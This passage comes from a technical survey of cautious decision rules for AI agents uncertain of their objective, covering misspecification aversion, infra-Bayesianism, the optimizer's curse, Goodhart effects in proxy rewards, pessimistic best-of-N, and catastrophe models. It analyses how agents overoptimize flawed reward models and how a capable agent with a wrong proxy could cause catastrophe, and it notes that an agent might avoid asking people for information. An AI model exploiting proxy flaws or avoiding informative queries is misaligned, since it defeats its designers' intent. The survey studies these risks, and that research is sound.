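The central axiom is another weakened form of independence. If the agent prefers a lottery to a sure amount, it must still do so after both are mixed with any other lottery. A preference for the sure amount may not survive mixing, because mixing removes the appeal of certainty. Two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, are enough to produce a pattern common in experiments. The agent prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which it values at $2,904. But when both chances are divided by four, it prefers the 20% chance of $4,000, which it values at $535, to the 25% chance of $3,000, which it values at $530.

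This rule avoids the problem of units that affects averages over objectives. Certainty equivalents are in dollars, so multiplying one utility function by a thousand doesn't change them. However, every function in W ranks more money above less, and the functions differ only in their attitudes to risk. Candidate objectives can also differ in which outcomes they count as good. To use the rule, a designer would need something that is valuable under every candidate to use in place of money, and there may be no such thing. The rule also gives the utility functions no probabilities, so a very unlikely candidate can determine the agent's choice.

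### Fear that every model is wrong

An agent can be unsure which of its models is right and still take for granted that one of them is. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Their example is a policy maker with several climate models who doesn't know which one is best (ambiguity) and also suspects that all of them are too simple (misspecification). Let Q be the set of models that the agent has good reasons for. The agent ranks options by

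V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

Here p can be any distribution, including one with no scientific support, and the penalty c(p, q) measures how far p is from the model q. Distributions far from every model in Q carry a large penalty, so they have little influence. If the penalty is infinite for everything outside Q, the rule becomes maxmin. A maxmin agent therefore accounts for uncertainty about which of its models is right, but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

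The special case with one model q and a penalty based on relative entropy is the multiplier criterion:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ · KL(p‖q) }, where KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

KL is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, and λ is again the price of departing from q. To find the minimum, let Z = E_q[exp(−u/λ)], and let p* = q · exp(−u/λ)/Z, a distribution that shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Taking logarithms gives u = λ(log q − log p* − log Z). Putting this into the criterion turns it into

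E_p[u] + λ · KL(p‖q) = λ · KL(p‖p*) − λ · log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = p*. The minimum is therefore

−λ · log E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

which is the formula that Hahami and colleagues apply to language models.

To use it for an uncertain objective, we can treat the question of which objective is true as the unknown state of the world, and the posterior as q. (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues work with uncertainty about the world, but they remark that a modest reframing could put unknown parameters into the utility function.) The running example then gives:

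| λ | A's probability in the worst case for Bold | Bold | Modest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (expected value) | 0.80 | 6.8 | 3.6 | Bold |
| 20 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 3.5 | Bold |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 3.5 | Modest |

Modest's value hardly changes, because A and B have nearly all the probability and Modest has similar payoffs under both. The agent switches at a λ of about 8.

The posterior also needs a new interpretation if none of the candidates is exactly right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues propose that "A has a probability of 0.80" then means that A is 80% likely to be the best approximation on the list, rather than 80% likely to be true.

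They also prove that an agent that satisfies certainty-independence must use plain maxmin over its models. An agent that fears misspecification has to give up part of that axiom too, and its caution then depends on the size of the stakes. If we multiply every payoff in the example by four, the agent with λ = 20 switches from Bold to Modest, scoring Bold at 5.2 and Modest at 13.9. A maxmin agent's choice wouldn't change. So a designer who rescales a reward function for convenience may unintentionally change how cautious a misspecification-averse agent is.

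*Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) uses separate parameters for fear of ambiguity and fear of misspecification. In one example, a monopolist who doesn't know what buyers will pay sets the price with the highest worst-case profit across a list of possible distributions. This price is extremely cautious about which distribution on the list is right, but Ball and Kattwinkel had found that an arbitrarily small error in the list itself can reduce the guaranteed profit to zero. Maselli shows that the guarantee survives small errors if the monopolist also has some fear of misspecification.

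### Worst cases within hypotheses, learning across them

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of work by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is motivated by the same worry. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates it with a sequence of coin flips: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A Bayesian who assumes that the coin has some fixed bias never learns to predict the sequence well. After 31 flips, the Bayesian thinks the next flip is 67% likely to be heads, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By then the Bayesian's probability of heads has fallen to 34%, and the next 64 flips are all heads.

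In a comment on the post, Kosoy argues that an agent in the real world can't avoid this kind of error. To avoid it, the agent would need a set of hypotheses that is simple enough to write down, feasible to learn and rich enough to include an exact description of the universe. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that such a set exists.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent has an ordinary prior over these hypotheses and learns which ones fit its evidence. Within each hypothesis it assumes the worst. It chooses the policy with the highest value of

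Σ P(h) · min over p in h of E_p[reward]

The post's main example is a game with two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. An agent called Omega picks one of the questions, and the player can either bet on the answer, winning $1.10 or losing $1, or refuse to bet. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain five cents a round. But Omega predicts the player's answers and, if the player will get either question wrong, asks that one. The player is then right a quarter of the time and loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian who makes no assumption about how Omega chooses finds that every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so it refuses. The Bayesian can therefore be exploited in this game, although the sure-loss argument is meant to show that agents who violate the axioms are the exploitable ones.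 *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has since compared infra-Bayesian agents with standard learners.

Such an agent assumes the worst only about things it can't learn. One objection is that it would be paranoid and might, for instance, make no plans because it could have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that one of the agent's hypotheses puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and that the agent will learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

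This is a good reply when experience can resolve the uncertainty. But the theory was built for uncertainty about the environment, and even unlimited demonstrations may not identify a single objective. If the agent's hypothesis allows several, the agent will assume the worst about them indefinitely, and the complaint is stronger.

### When the posterior is confidently wrong

Misspecification is the most common reason for wanting a cautious agent, but cautious rules can fail to protect against it. Suppose the true objective is B, but the agent gives A a probability of 0.999. Bold's standard deviation falls from 6.4 to about 0.5, so the penalty on spread almost disappears when the agent most needs it. Under a lower confidence bound with k = 1, Bold now scores 9.5 and Modest scores 3.9, so the agent picks Bold and gets −6.

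This kind of error is easy to produce. In the earlier example with two trajectories, a person whose true β is 1 will pick the worse one in all three comparisons about 2% of the time. An agent that correctly assumes β = 1 will then give the wrong candidate a probability of 95%, which leaves some room for caution. An agent that assumes β = 3 will give it a probability of 99.99%.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) describes agents that apply maxmin to a set of priors. As the agent updates them on evidence, the priors grow more alike, and with unlimited data they all converge on the best available model. Taking the minimum then has no effect, and the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian. A designer wants this if the best available model is true, but if it is false, more data removes the agent's caution without correcting its error.

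We can compare rules by how cautious each must be before it picks Modest over Bold. The rule in the last row gives weight 1 − ε to the posterior mean and ε to the worst payoff under any candidate on the list, whatever that candidate's probability.

| Rule | A at 0.80 | A at 0.999 | A at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | k above 0.59 | k above 14 | never |
| CVaR | α below 46% | α below 0.23% | never |
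| Multiplier criterion | λ below 8.2 | λ below 1.5 | never |
| Posterior mixed with worst case | ε above 0.39 | ε above 0.54 | ε above 0.55 |

The multiplier criterion works better than the lower confidence bound because its exponential gives great weight to bad outcomes even when they are improbable. But it fails completely once B and C have zero probability, because KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever p gives any probability to something that q rules out. Those objectives then have no effect on the criterion, however small λ is.

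Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues trace this to one of their axioms, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two options if every model on the list assigns probability 1 to the two having the same result. An agent that is certain of A would then be indifferent between Bold and an option that matches Bold under A but scores −1,000 under B. Without this axiom, the penalty c(p, q) can be finite even for possibilities that q rules out.

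The rule in the last row avoids the problem in a similar way. It is a maxmin rule, and an infra-Bayesian agent would follow it if the agent gave weight ε to a hypothesis that puts no constraint on which candidate is true. The worst-case rule and minimax regret also avoid the problem, because they don't use probabilities.

The drawback is that these rules keep an agent cautious even when its posterior is right. If A is true, an agent that picks Modest gets 4 instead of 10. In this example, ε must also be more than half to protect a confident agent. The right ε depends heavily on which other candidates are on the list. If the list includes a candidate under which Bold and Modest both score −1,000, an ε of 1% is enough to make an agent that is certain of A choose Wait. None of the rules helps with an objective that isn't on the list.

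*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) shows another side of this trade-off. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. Its two hypotheses are that the fall broke one cupcake and that it broke ten. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact, which ought to make ten broken cupcakes less likely. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately and keeps both in its set, both still count fully in the worst case. This would be true even if the passer-by reported that the first 990 were intact.

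Their solution is to give each hypothesis a weight and reduce it when the hypothesis predicts the evidence badly. After the report about the first 100, the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls from 1 to about 0.39. With enough evidence from a stable source, the weights settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, and the rule becomes expected utility. The robot now learns, but if its model of the evidence is wrong, the weights will be wrong too, and it can become confident for bad reasons. To stay cautious despite such an error, an agent must never fully trust its model, whatever the evidence seems to show.

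### Changed plans and unwelcome information

The main objections to ambiguity aversion as a standard of rationality concern decisions over time. Suppose a maxmin agent holds a ticket for Ellsberg's urn that pays $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. The agent also bets on red or black, and wins $100 if the ball is that color. If it must bet before the draw and considers every mixture of black and yellow possible, it will choose black, because black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while red could leave it with only 1/3.

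Now suppose that before the agent bets, someone draws the ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. If the agent updates each distribution in its set, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The agent therefore bets on red although it had planned to bet on black, which makes it dynamically inconsistent.

It can also make the agent avoid free information. An agent that foresees its change of mind knows that it will bet on red if it hears about the colour, and it values that plan at $33 in advance. If it hears nothing, it will bet on black, which it values at $67. It would therefore pay up to $33 not to be told. This is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to learn what people want, because the agent might have a reason not to ask.

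One reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues set up their investment example this way to leave dynamic consistency aside. A designer can hold a machine to a plan more easily than people can hold themselves to one. But planning for every possible message takes a lot of work, and the agent will sometimes have to take actions that look wrong by its current estimates.

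Another reply is that not every cautious rule has the problem. When each candidate objective fixes the payoff of every option, as in the running example, ranking options by the multiplier criterion is the same as ranking them by

E_q[−exp(−r/λ)]

This is expected utility with each reward r replaced by −exp(−r/λ). An agent that follows it and updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans and never gives up reward to avoid free information. Its risk aversion also makes it willing to give up more reward to learn which objective is true. With λ = 5, it would give up 3.5, compared with 1.58 for an expected-value maximizer. However, a critic can then say that the agent is simply risk-averse about reward, and so is again counting risk twice.

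Even Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for violating the sure-thing principle debatable as a matter of rationality. They claim only that many people who violate it would still think their choices justified after reflection. Axioms can show that an attitude is coherent, but not that it is wise. The axioms behind the multiplier criterion allow both λ = 20, which leads to Bold, and λ = 5, which leads to Modest, and would do so even if the agent's posterior were perfectly accurate. Which value is wiser depends on how often learned objectives are wrong and how bad the mistakes are.

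## Why the best-looking option tends to be overrated

A learned objective tends to overrate the option the agent chooses, even when its ratings are right on average. An option usually ranks highest partly because it is good and partly because the agent has overestimated it. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the effect's name to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

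### Disappointment without bias

Suppose three options each have a true value of zero, and the agent's estimate of each contains a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85 even though the option is worth zero. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Searching more widely makes the problem worse because it gives the agent more errors to choose from.

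A short derivation, of the kind found in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020), shows that the result doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, and i* the option with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is never below the estimate of any particular option, so

E[V of i*] ≥ max over i of μᵢ ≥ E[μ of i*]

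On average, the agent expects at least as much as the best option is worth, and it gets at most that.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced several figures that a faulty simulation had made too low. These are some of the corrected ones for three options, with distances in units of the noise:

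| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figure for disappointment at a distance of 1 was 0.22, so an agent can choose well most of the time and still expect far too much from its choices.

The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 classification of Goodhart effects. In a regressional effect, the measure is the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise that inflates it. In an extremal effect, the measure follows the true value in ordinary cases but not in the extreme ones that a strong optimizer looks for. An agent can use a prior to correct a regressional effect fairly easily if it knows roughly how good options usually are and how noisy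 its estimates are. To correct an extremal effect, it has to know where the measure stops following the true value.

### What a good prior corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent estimates option X at 3, with a noise standard deviation of 2, and option Y at 1.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. In this setting

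posterior mean = estimate / (1 + noise²)

| Option | Estimate | Noise | Posterior mean | Lower confidence bound on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 − 2k |
| Y | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 0.5k |

X has the higher raw estimate, but Y has the higher posterior mean, because a value of 3 would be unusual among options like these and an estimate this noisy is weak evidence for it. Y also has the better lower confidence bound when k is greater than 1, so a cautious agent and a well-informed Bayesian would both choose Y here.

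However, only the Bayesian has removed the curse. The agent's choice depends only on its data, and an option's posterior mean is by definition its average true value given those data. So whichever option the agent picks, that option's average true value equals its posterior mean. This holds for any number of options, provided the prior and the noise model are correct.

Bold's score of 6.8 in the running example is already a posterior mean. If the probabilities of A, B and C are right, agents in this position that pick Bold will get 6.8 on average, so Goodhart effects give them no reason to prefer Modest. Goodhart effects support caution only as a substitute for a correct prior, when the agent's own prior is missing or wrong. Armstrong's conditions for trusting an extreme policy also fail in that case.

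The lower confidence bound is a fairly rough approximation to the posterior mean. To rank X and Y exactly as the posterior means do, k would have to be twice Y's estimate, so no fixed k works everywhere. For below-average options, noise even has opposite effects under the two methods. It makes a bad estimate less believable, which raises the posterior mean, but the lower confidence bound always counts noise against the option. For example, an estimate of −1 with a noise of 2 has a posterior mean of −0.2, which beats the −0.4 of an estimate of −0.5 with a noise of 0.5.

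Using both corrections can also make the agent choose the option with the lower expected value. If X's estimate were 7, its posterior mean would be 1.4, against 1.2 for Y. Applying a lower confidence bound to the posterior would then switch the agent back to Y at any k above 0.45, losing 0.2 on average.

The penalty is useful when the prior is bad. An agent that overestimates how much true values vary will trust X's estimate too much, and it picks X if it assumes a variance above 3.5 instead of the correct 1. At an assumed variance of 100, it barely shrinks the estimates, and the posterior means are 2.9 for X and 1.5 for Y. A lower confidence bound on this faulty posterior chooses Y once k is above about 0.95, which is the choice the agent would have made with the correct prior and no penalty.

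### A proxy that points slightly the wrong way

A Goodhart effect can occur without noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains geometrically how optimizing a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one, can first help and then do harm. A policy's total reward is w(π) · R, so we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its weights w(π). The points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space.

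Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first steps increase both. But when the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, and sliding in the direction that increases the proxy may decrease the true reward.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to spend on two goods, x and y. A unit of x costs 1 and a unit of y costs 0.5. The true reward is x, but the proxy is x + y, which is at a 45-degree angle to the true reward. Training increases both goods equally until the money runs out at x = y = 0.67. After that, the only way to increase the proxy is to trade x for the cheaper y. The agent ends with 2 units of y and no x, which maximizes the proxy but returns the true reward to zero.

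A designer who knows that the proxy is at most θ degrees off can train for the worst case instead. The agent then maximizes the lowest reward it could get under any reward function within that angle (and of the same length as the proxy). Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is the same as maximizing

(part of w(π) along the proxy) − tan θ · (part of w(π) at right angles to it)

In the budget example with θ = 45°, the expression is proportional to the smaller of x and y, so the agent stops at 0.67 of each. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an early-stopping rule for ordinary training, which ends training once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's length.

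They tested the stopping rule in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also relies on a correct θ. In the budget example, a designer who believed the proxy was less than 18 degrees off would let the agent go all the way to y.

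As with Armstrong's two squares, an agent that has probabilities for its objectives may not want this protection. If the true reward is equally likely to be x or y, the posterior mean points in the same direction as the proxy, and buying only y gives an average reward of 1, compared with 0.67 for the compromise. So the geometry supports worst-case training for a designer who wants a guarantee or distrusts the probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent with the right probabilities should be cautious.

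### Low average error is not enough

Checking that the learned model is accurate on new data is not enough to rule out this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a model can pass this check and still mislead an optimizer completely.

In one of their examples, the outcome of a treatment depends on a dose t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from zero to its maximum at a dose of 1 − ε, then falls back to zero at a dose of 1. Analysts with unlimited data spread evenly across all doses fit a straight line through the origin. If the maximum is 1 and ε = 0.01, the line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of 0.0033, so its typical error is about 0.06. Analysts who use the line to pick the best dose would choose 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 but the true outcome is zero.

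As ε shrinks, the average error approaches zero while the overestimate at the chosen dose approaches 1. Testing the recommendation with a second model fitted to fresh data doesn't help, because the second model produces the same line. Penalizing the spread of the posterior doesn't help either, because a Bayesian who considers only straight lines becomes certain of the slope.

The curse can persist even when the correct model is on the list. In another example, a person's outcome depends on a trait x, with coefficient b, but not on which of two cities the person lives in. Almost all the data come from one city, so they can hardly distinguish an effect of the trait from an effect of the trait in that city. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients, splits the effect evenly between these two effects. The fitted model therefore predicts a gain of about 0.2b from sorting people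 between the cities, although sorting achieves nothing. If the analysts adjust the amount of shrinkage in a certain way, this false gain remains even as the data grow and the average error goes to zero.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States, with job outcomes that no assignment could improve. The standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies produced new estimates that don't rely on a model, and these do support a real gain. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized a decision with an estimated model, 53 also used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model for both. Three of the 53 tried optimizing for the worst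 case over the model's parameters, but this protects against a wrong parameter only if the form of the model is right.

Staying close to decisions for which data exist is a more promising kind of caution. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, looked for policies whose improvement over an existing policy would pass a statistical test. The policy most likely to pass stays near the existing one and makes a small but well-supported improvement. Beyond that point, any increase in the expected outcome weakens the evidence.

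### Picking the best of N answers

Developers of language models often draw N answers from a model, score each with a reward model and return the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, is an optimizer whose strength is simply N. We can see what happens as N grows by using the dose example. Suppose the agent draws N doses at random and takes the one with the highest prediction:

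| N | Average predicted outcome | Average true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The agent does best at N = 14. With larger samples, it finds more doses above 0.99, where the line is badly wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much any method of this kind can guarantee. They assume that the reward model's error is small on average over the answers that the base model itself produces:

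ε² = average over the base model's answers of (estimated reward − true reward)²

They also need a measure of how well the base model covers good answers. Let π* be the policy we would like to match, π₀ the base model, and

C = average over π*'s answers y of π*(y)/π₀(y)

C is large if π* often gives answers that the base model rarely gives. The following table shows how far each method can fall short of π*, for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the factor of 1/4 in the first row.

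| Method | Shortfall | With ε = 0.01 and C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, in the worst case | at least ¼ · √C · ε | 0.01 |
| Best-of-N with the ideal N | up to about (C · ε²)^(1/3) | 0.12 |
| Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method | up to about √C · ε | 0.04 |

For best-of-N, the bound at a given N has two parts:

C · log(1/ε)/N + √N · ε

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the sample also contains more answers that the reward model overrates. A designer can choose N to balance the two, but Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no N does better than about ε^(2/3). The pessimistic method's bound shrinks in proportion to ε, the best possible rate.

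The pessimistic method works because of a standard inequality. If a policy π has coverage C(π), defined in the same way as C, then

average error of the reward model on π's answers ≤ √C(π) · ε

The reward model's errors can therefore hurt a policy badly only if the policy moves far from the base model. The method maximizes the average estimated reward minus γ · (C(π) − 1)/2, where the risk parameter γ sets the penalty for moving away. The resulting policy never picks an answer that scores below some threshold, and it picks each of the others with a probability proportional to the base model's probability times the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. In the dose example with γ = 0.02, the agent chooses among roughly the top fifth of doses and gets 0.89 on average. Once N is large enough for the method to work properly, drawing more doses no longer does harm.

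Pessimism is optimal here in the sense that, apart from constant factors, no other method offers a better guarantee across all the true reward functions compatible with a given ε and C. This is a worst-case standard, so the theorem doesn't show that pessimism is better on average. An agent with a correct prior over the reward model's errors could do at least as well on average by maximizing the posterior mean. The ideal γ also depends on ε and C, which designers usually don't know.

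Best-of-N has a guarantee nearly as good as pessimism's if π* never makes any answer much more likely than the base model does and the designer chooses N well. Huang and colleagues suspect that this explains their modest experimental results, since each answer in their tests was either right or wrong. They compared the methods at N = 8,192 with the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a much stronger reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, even though the pessimistic method's risk parameter was tuned.

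### Penalizing the suspicious answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative because it discourages every departure from the base model, even towards better answers. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. To calculate it, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The penalty grows with the network's error on a new answer, because a large error means the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. The result is a lower confidence bound with the network's error in place of the standard deviation.

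In a simplified setting with linear rewards, the penalized choice provably beats best-of-N, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest, by an amount that grows at least as fast as √log(N). As N grows, the penalized choice's shortfall from the truly best of the N answers also becomes a negligible fraction of that answer's value. A small example suggests where √log(N) comes from. Each answer has a true quality q and an irrelevant feature s, which follow independent standard bell curves, and the reward model scores the answer as q + s. The best q among N answers grows like √(2 · log N). Because s affects the score as much as q does, the answer that best-of-N picks has on average only about 71% of that quality. At N = 1,000 this is 2.3 instead of 3.2. A penalty on large values of s recovers most of the difference. Best-of-N never gets worse in this example as N grows, but the gap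 between its pick and the best available answer widens.

The theorem requires strong conditions on the rewards, the base model and the penalty network, and Yu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics set MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

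| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps, but the last column complicates the case for caution. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. An agent that does this discards its estimate of the objective, which isn't caution in any useful sense. The penalty may also partly reward good formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wrong, wordy answer near the top, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom, probably because the answer ignored the required format.

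### When optimism may be better

Caution can also make an agent miss good answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right attitude depends on how the reward model's scores are distributed near the top. They put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that

P(score is within u of the maximum) = u^(1/κ)

With κ = 10, about 79% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum. With κ = 1 it is 10%, and with κ = 0.1 it is one in ten billion. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail. (The term more often means that extreme values are unusually common for a distribution with no upper limit.)

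They compare Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, in a version that weights answers linearly by score, with an optimistic rule that weights them by exp(score/T). The smaller T is, the closer the optimistic rule comes to best-of-N. For each rule they derive an upper bound on the shortfall, which includes a penalty for relying on an imperfect reward model and a credit for the increase in score. When κ is small, good scores are rare, and the exponential rule earns more credit because it concentrates harder on them. When κ is large, its penalty grows as T shrinks:

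| Part of the bound for large κ, at T = 0.1 | Optimistic rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 25 · ε/κ | 0.21 · ε/κ |
| Credit | 0.90/κ | 0.45/κ |

By these figures, pessimism has the better bound when ε is above about 0.018, so the accuracy of the reward model matters as well as the tail. But the optimistic rule's penalty of 25 · ε/κ is a loose estimate. Calculating it directly gives about 1.1 · ε/κ, and then optimism has the better bound unless ε is above 0.5, which would be a very poor reward model. Comparing upper bounds can't settle which rule does better.

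The experiments give more direct support for adapting the rule. Hsu and colleagues estimate κ for each question from its highest scores and choose more pessimistically as κ rises. They tested this method with several small models and reward models, using up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, the optimistic rules typically improved and then declined, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic one and avoided the decline. Its estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers.

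A deeper problem is that κ describes the reward model's scores, not its errors. A rare answer with an outstanding score may be excellent, or the reward model may badly overrate it. The adaptive rule becomes more optimistic in either case, because the scores look the same.

### Where the data run out

All of these guarantees depend on information about the reward model's errors, which comes from answers that someone could check. If a policy takes an action the base model would never take, C(π) is infinite, and we can't tell from a small ε how good the action is. The pessimistic method never takes such actions. This is safe if the base model's usual behaviour is safe, but it rules out any improvement outside that behaviour.

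New situations cause a different problem, because ε differs from question to question. A designer might set γ = 0.0025 for questions like those in the earlier example, where ε = 0.01 and C = 16. If the reward model is much worse on an unfamiliar question, with ε = 0.3, the guarantee includes a term ε²/γ, which is now 36. Rewards only run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The designer could protect the agent by choosing a much larger γ from the start, but that would make it needlessly cautious on familiar questions.

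The penalty that Yu and colleagues trained on school mathematics also helped on quite different tasks, so a learned measure of familiarity can transfer to some extent. But their tests compared ordinary answers from a single model and used thousands of questions to measure the result. Nobody can estimate ε through repeated trials if the mistake would be irreversible.

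## Models of catastrophe and irreversible loss

An agent that pursues the wrong objective hard can do far more harm than the good it would do by pursuing the right one. A surgical robot that misunderstands its task may kill the patient, and later successes won't undo that. This is the asymmetric-stakes argument for caution. But an expected-value maximizer already weighs losses by their size, so the argument works only if the agent's calculation leaves something out.

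### What expected value already counts

Suppose Bold yields −1,000 under C instead of −6. With C at 1%, Bold's mean falls from 6.8 to −3.1, and a risk-neutral agent picks Modest without any extra caution. If the agent instead gives C a probability of 0.1% and moves the other 0.9% to B, Bold's mean is 5.8 and the agent picks Bold. The agent switches at about 0.32%, and its choice is correct in either case if its probabilities are correct.

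Extra caution therefore needs some reason to think that the agent underestimates the disaster. Underestimating the probability does more harm than overestimating it. An agent that believes 0.1% when the right figure is 1% picks Bold and loses 6.7 on average, while an agent that makes the opposite error loses only 2.2. But an agent that knows its estimate may be too low can allow for this by averaging over the possible figures. If it gives the 1% figure a one-in-four chance of being right and the 0.1% figure the rest, its average is 0.325%, which is just high enough to make it refuse Bold.

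The case for caution is stronger when the agent underestimates a catastrophic loss without knowing it. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) bases a precautionary principle partly on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. An agent that learns from people who make this mistake may copy it.

The reward scale can also hide how bad a disaster is. If a designer limits rewards to between −10 and 10, Bold's mean is 6.8 even with C at 1%, and the agent goes ahead. Learning from comparisons has a similar effect. In the model of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, a person choosing between nothing and an outcome worth −10 makes a mistake about once in 22,000 choices, and practically never makes one when the outcome is worth −1,000. Telling the two outcomes apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

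A cautious rule helps with some of these errors. When the agent wrongly gives C a probability of 0.1%, a lower confidence bound with any k above 0.07 makes it choose Modest, because the payoff of −1,000 greatly increases Bold's standard deviation. If the agent gives C a probability of one in a million, or the scale stops at −10, k has to exceed about 0.57, almost the same as if C were no worse than B. The penalty works well when the agent is right about the size of the disaster and only moderately wrong about its probability.

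### When competence is the danger

In the running example, disaster is one unlikely possibility among several. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which we should expect a capable agent to cause a disaster. In their model, the agent does not yet know its environment when a designer gives it a proxy reward function that scores outcomes. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

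One definition of catastrophe compares the agent with two others. The first has no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and the best average result it can achieve is roughly the value of the world before anyone deployed an AI. The second knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. The agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that lies between these two results.

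Random behaviour is safe in this model because serious damage takes skill. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over. By contrast, a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain a certain amount of information about the true reward:

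bits needed ≥ (1/a) · [ v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

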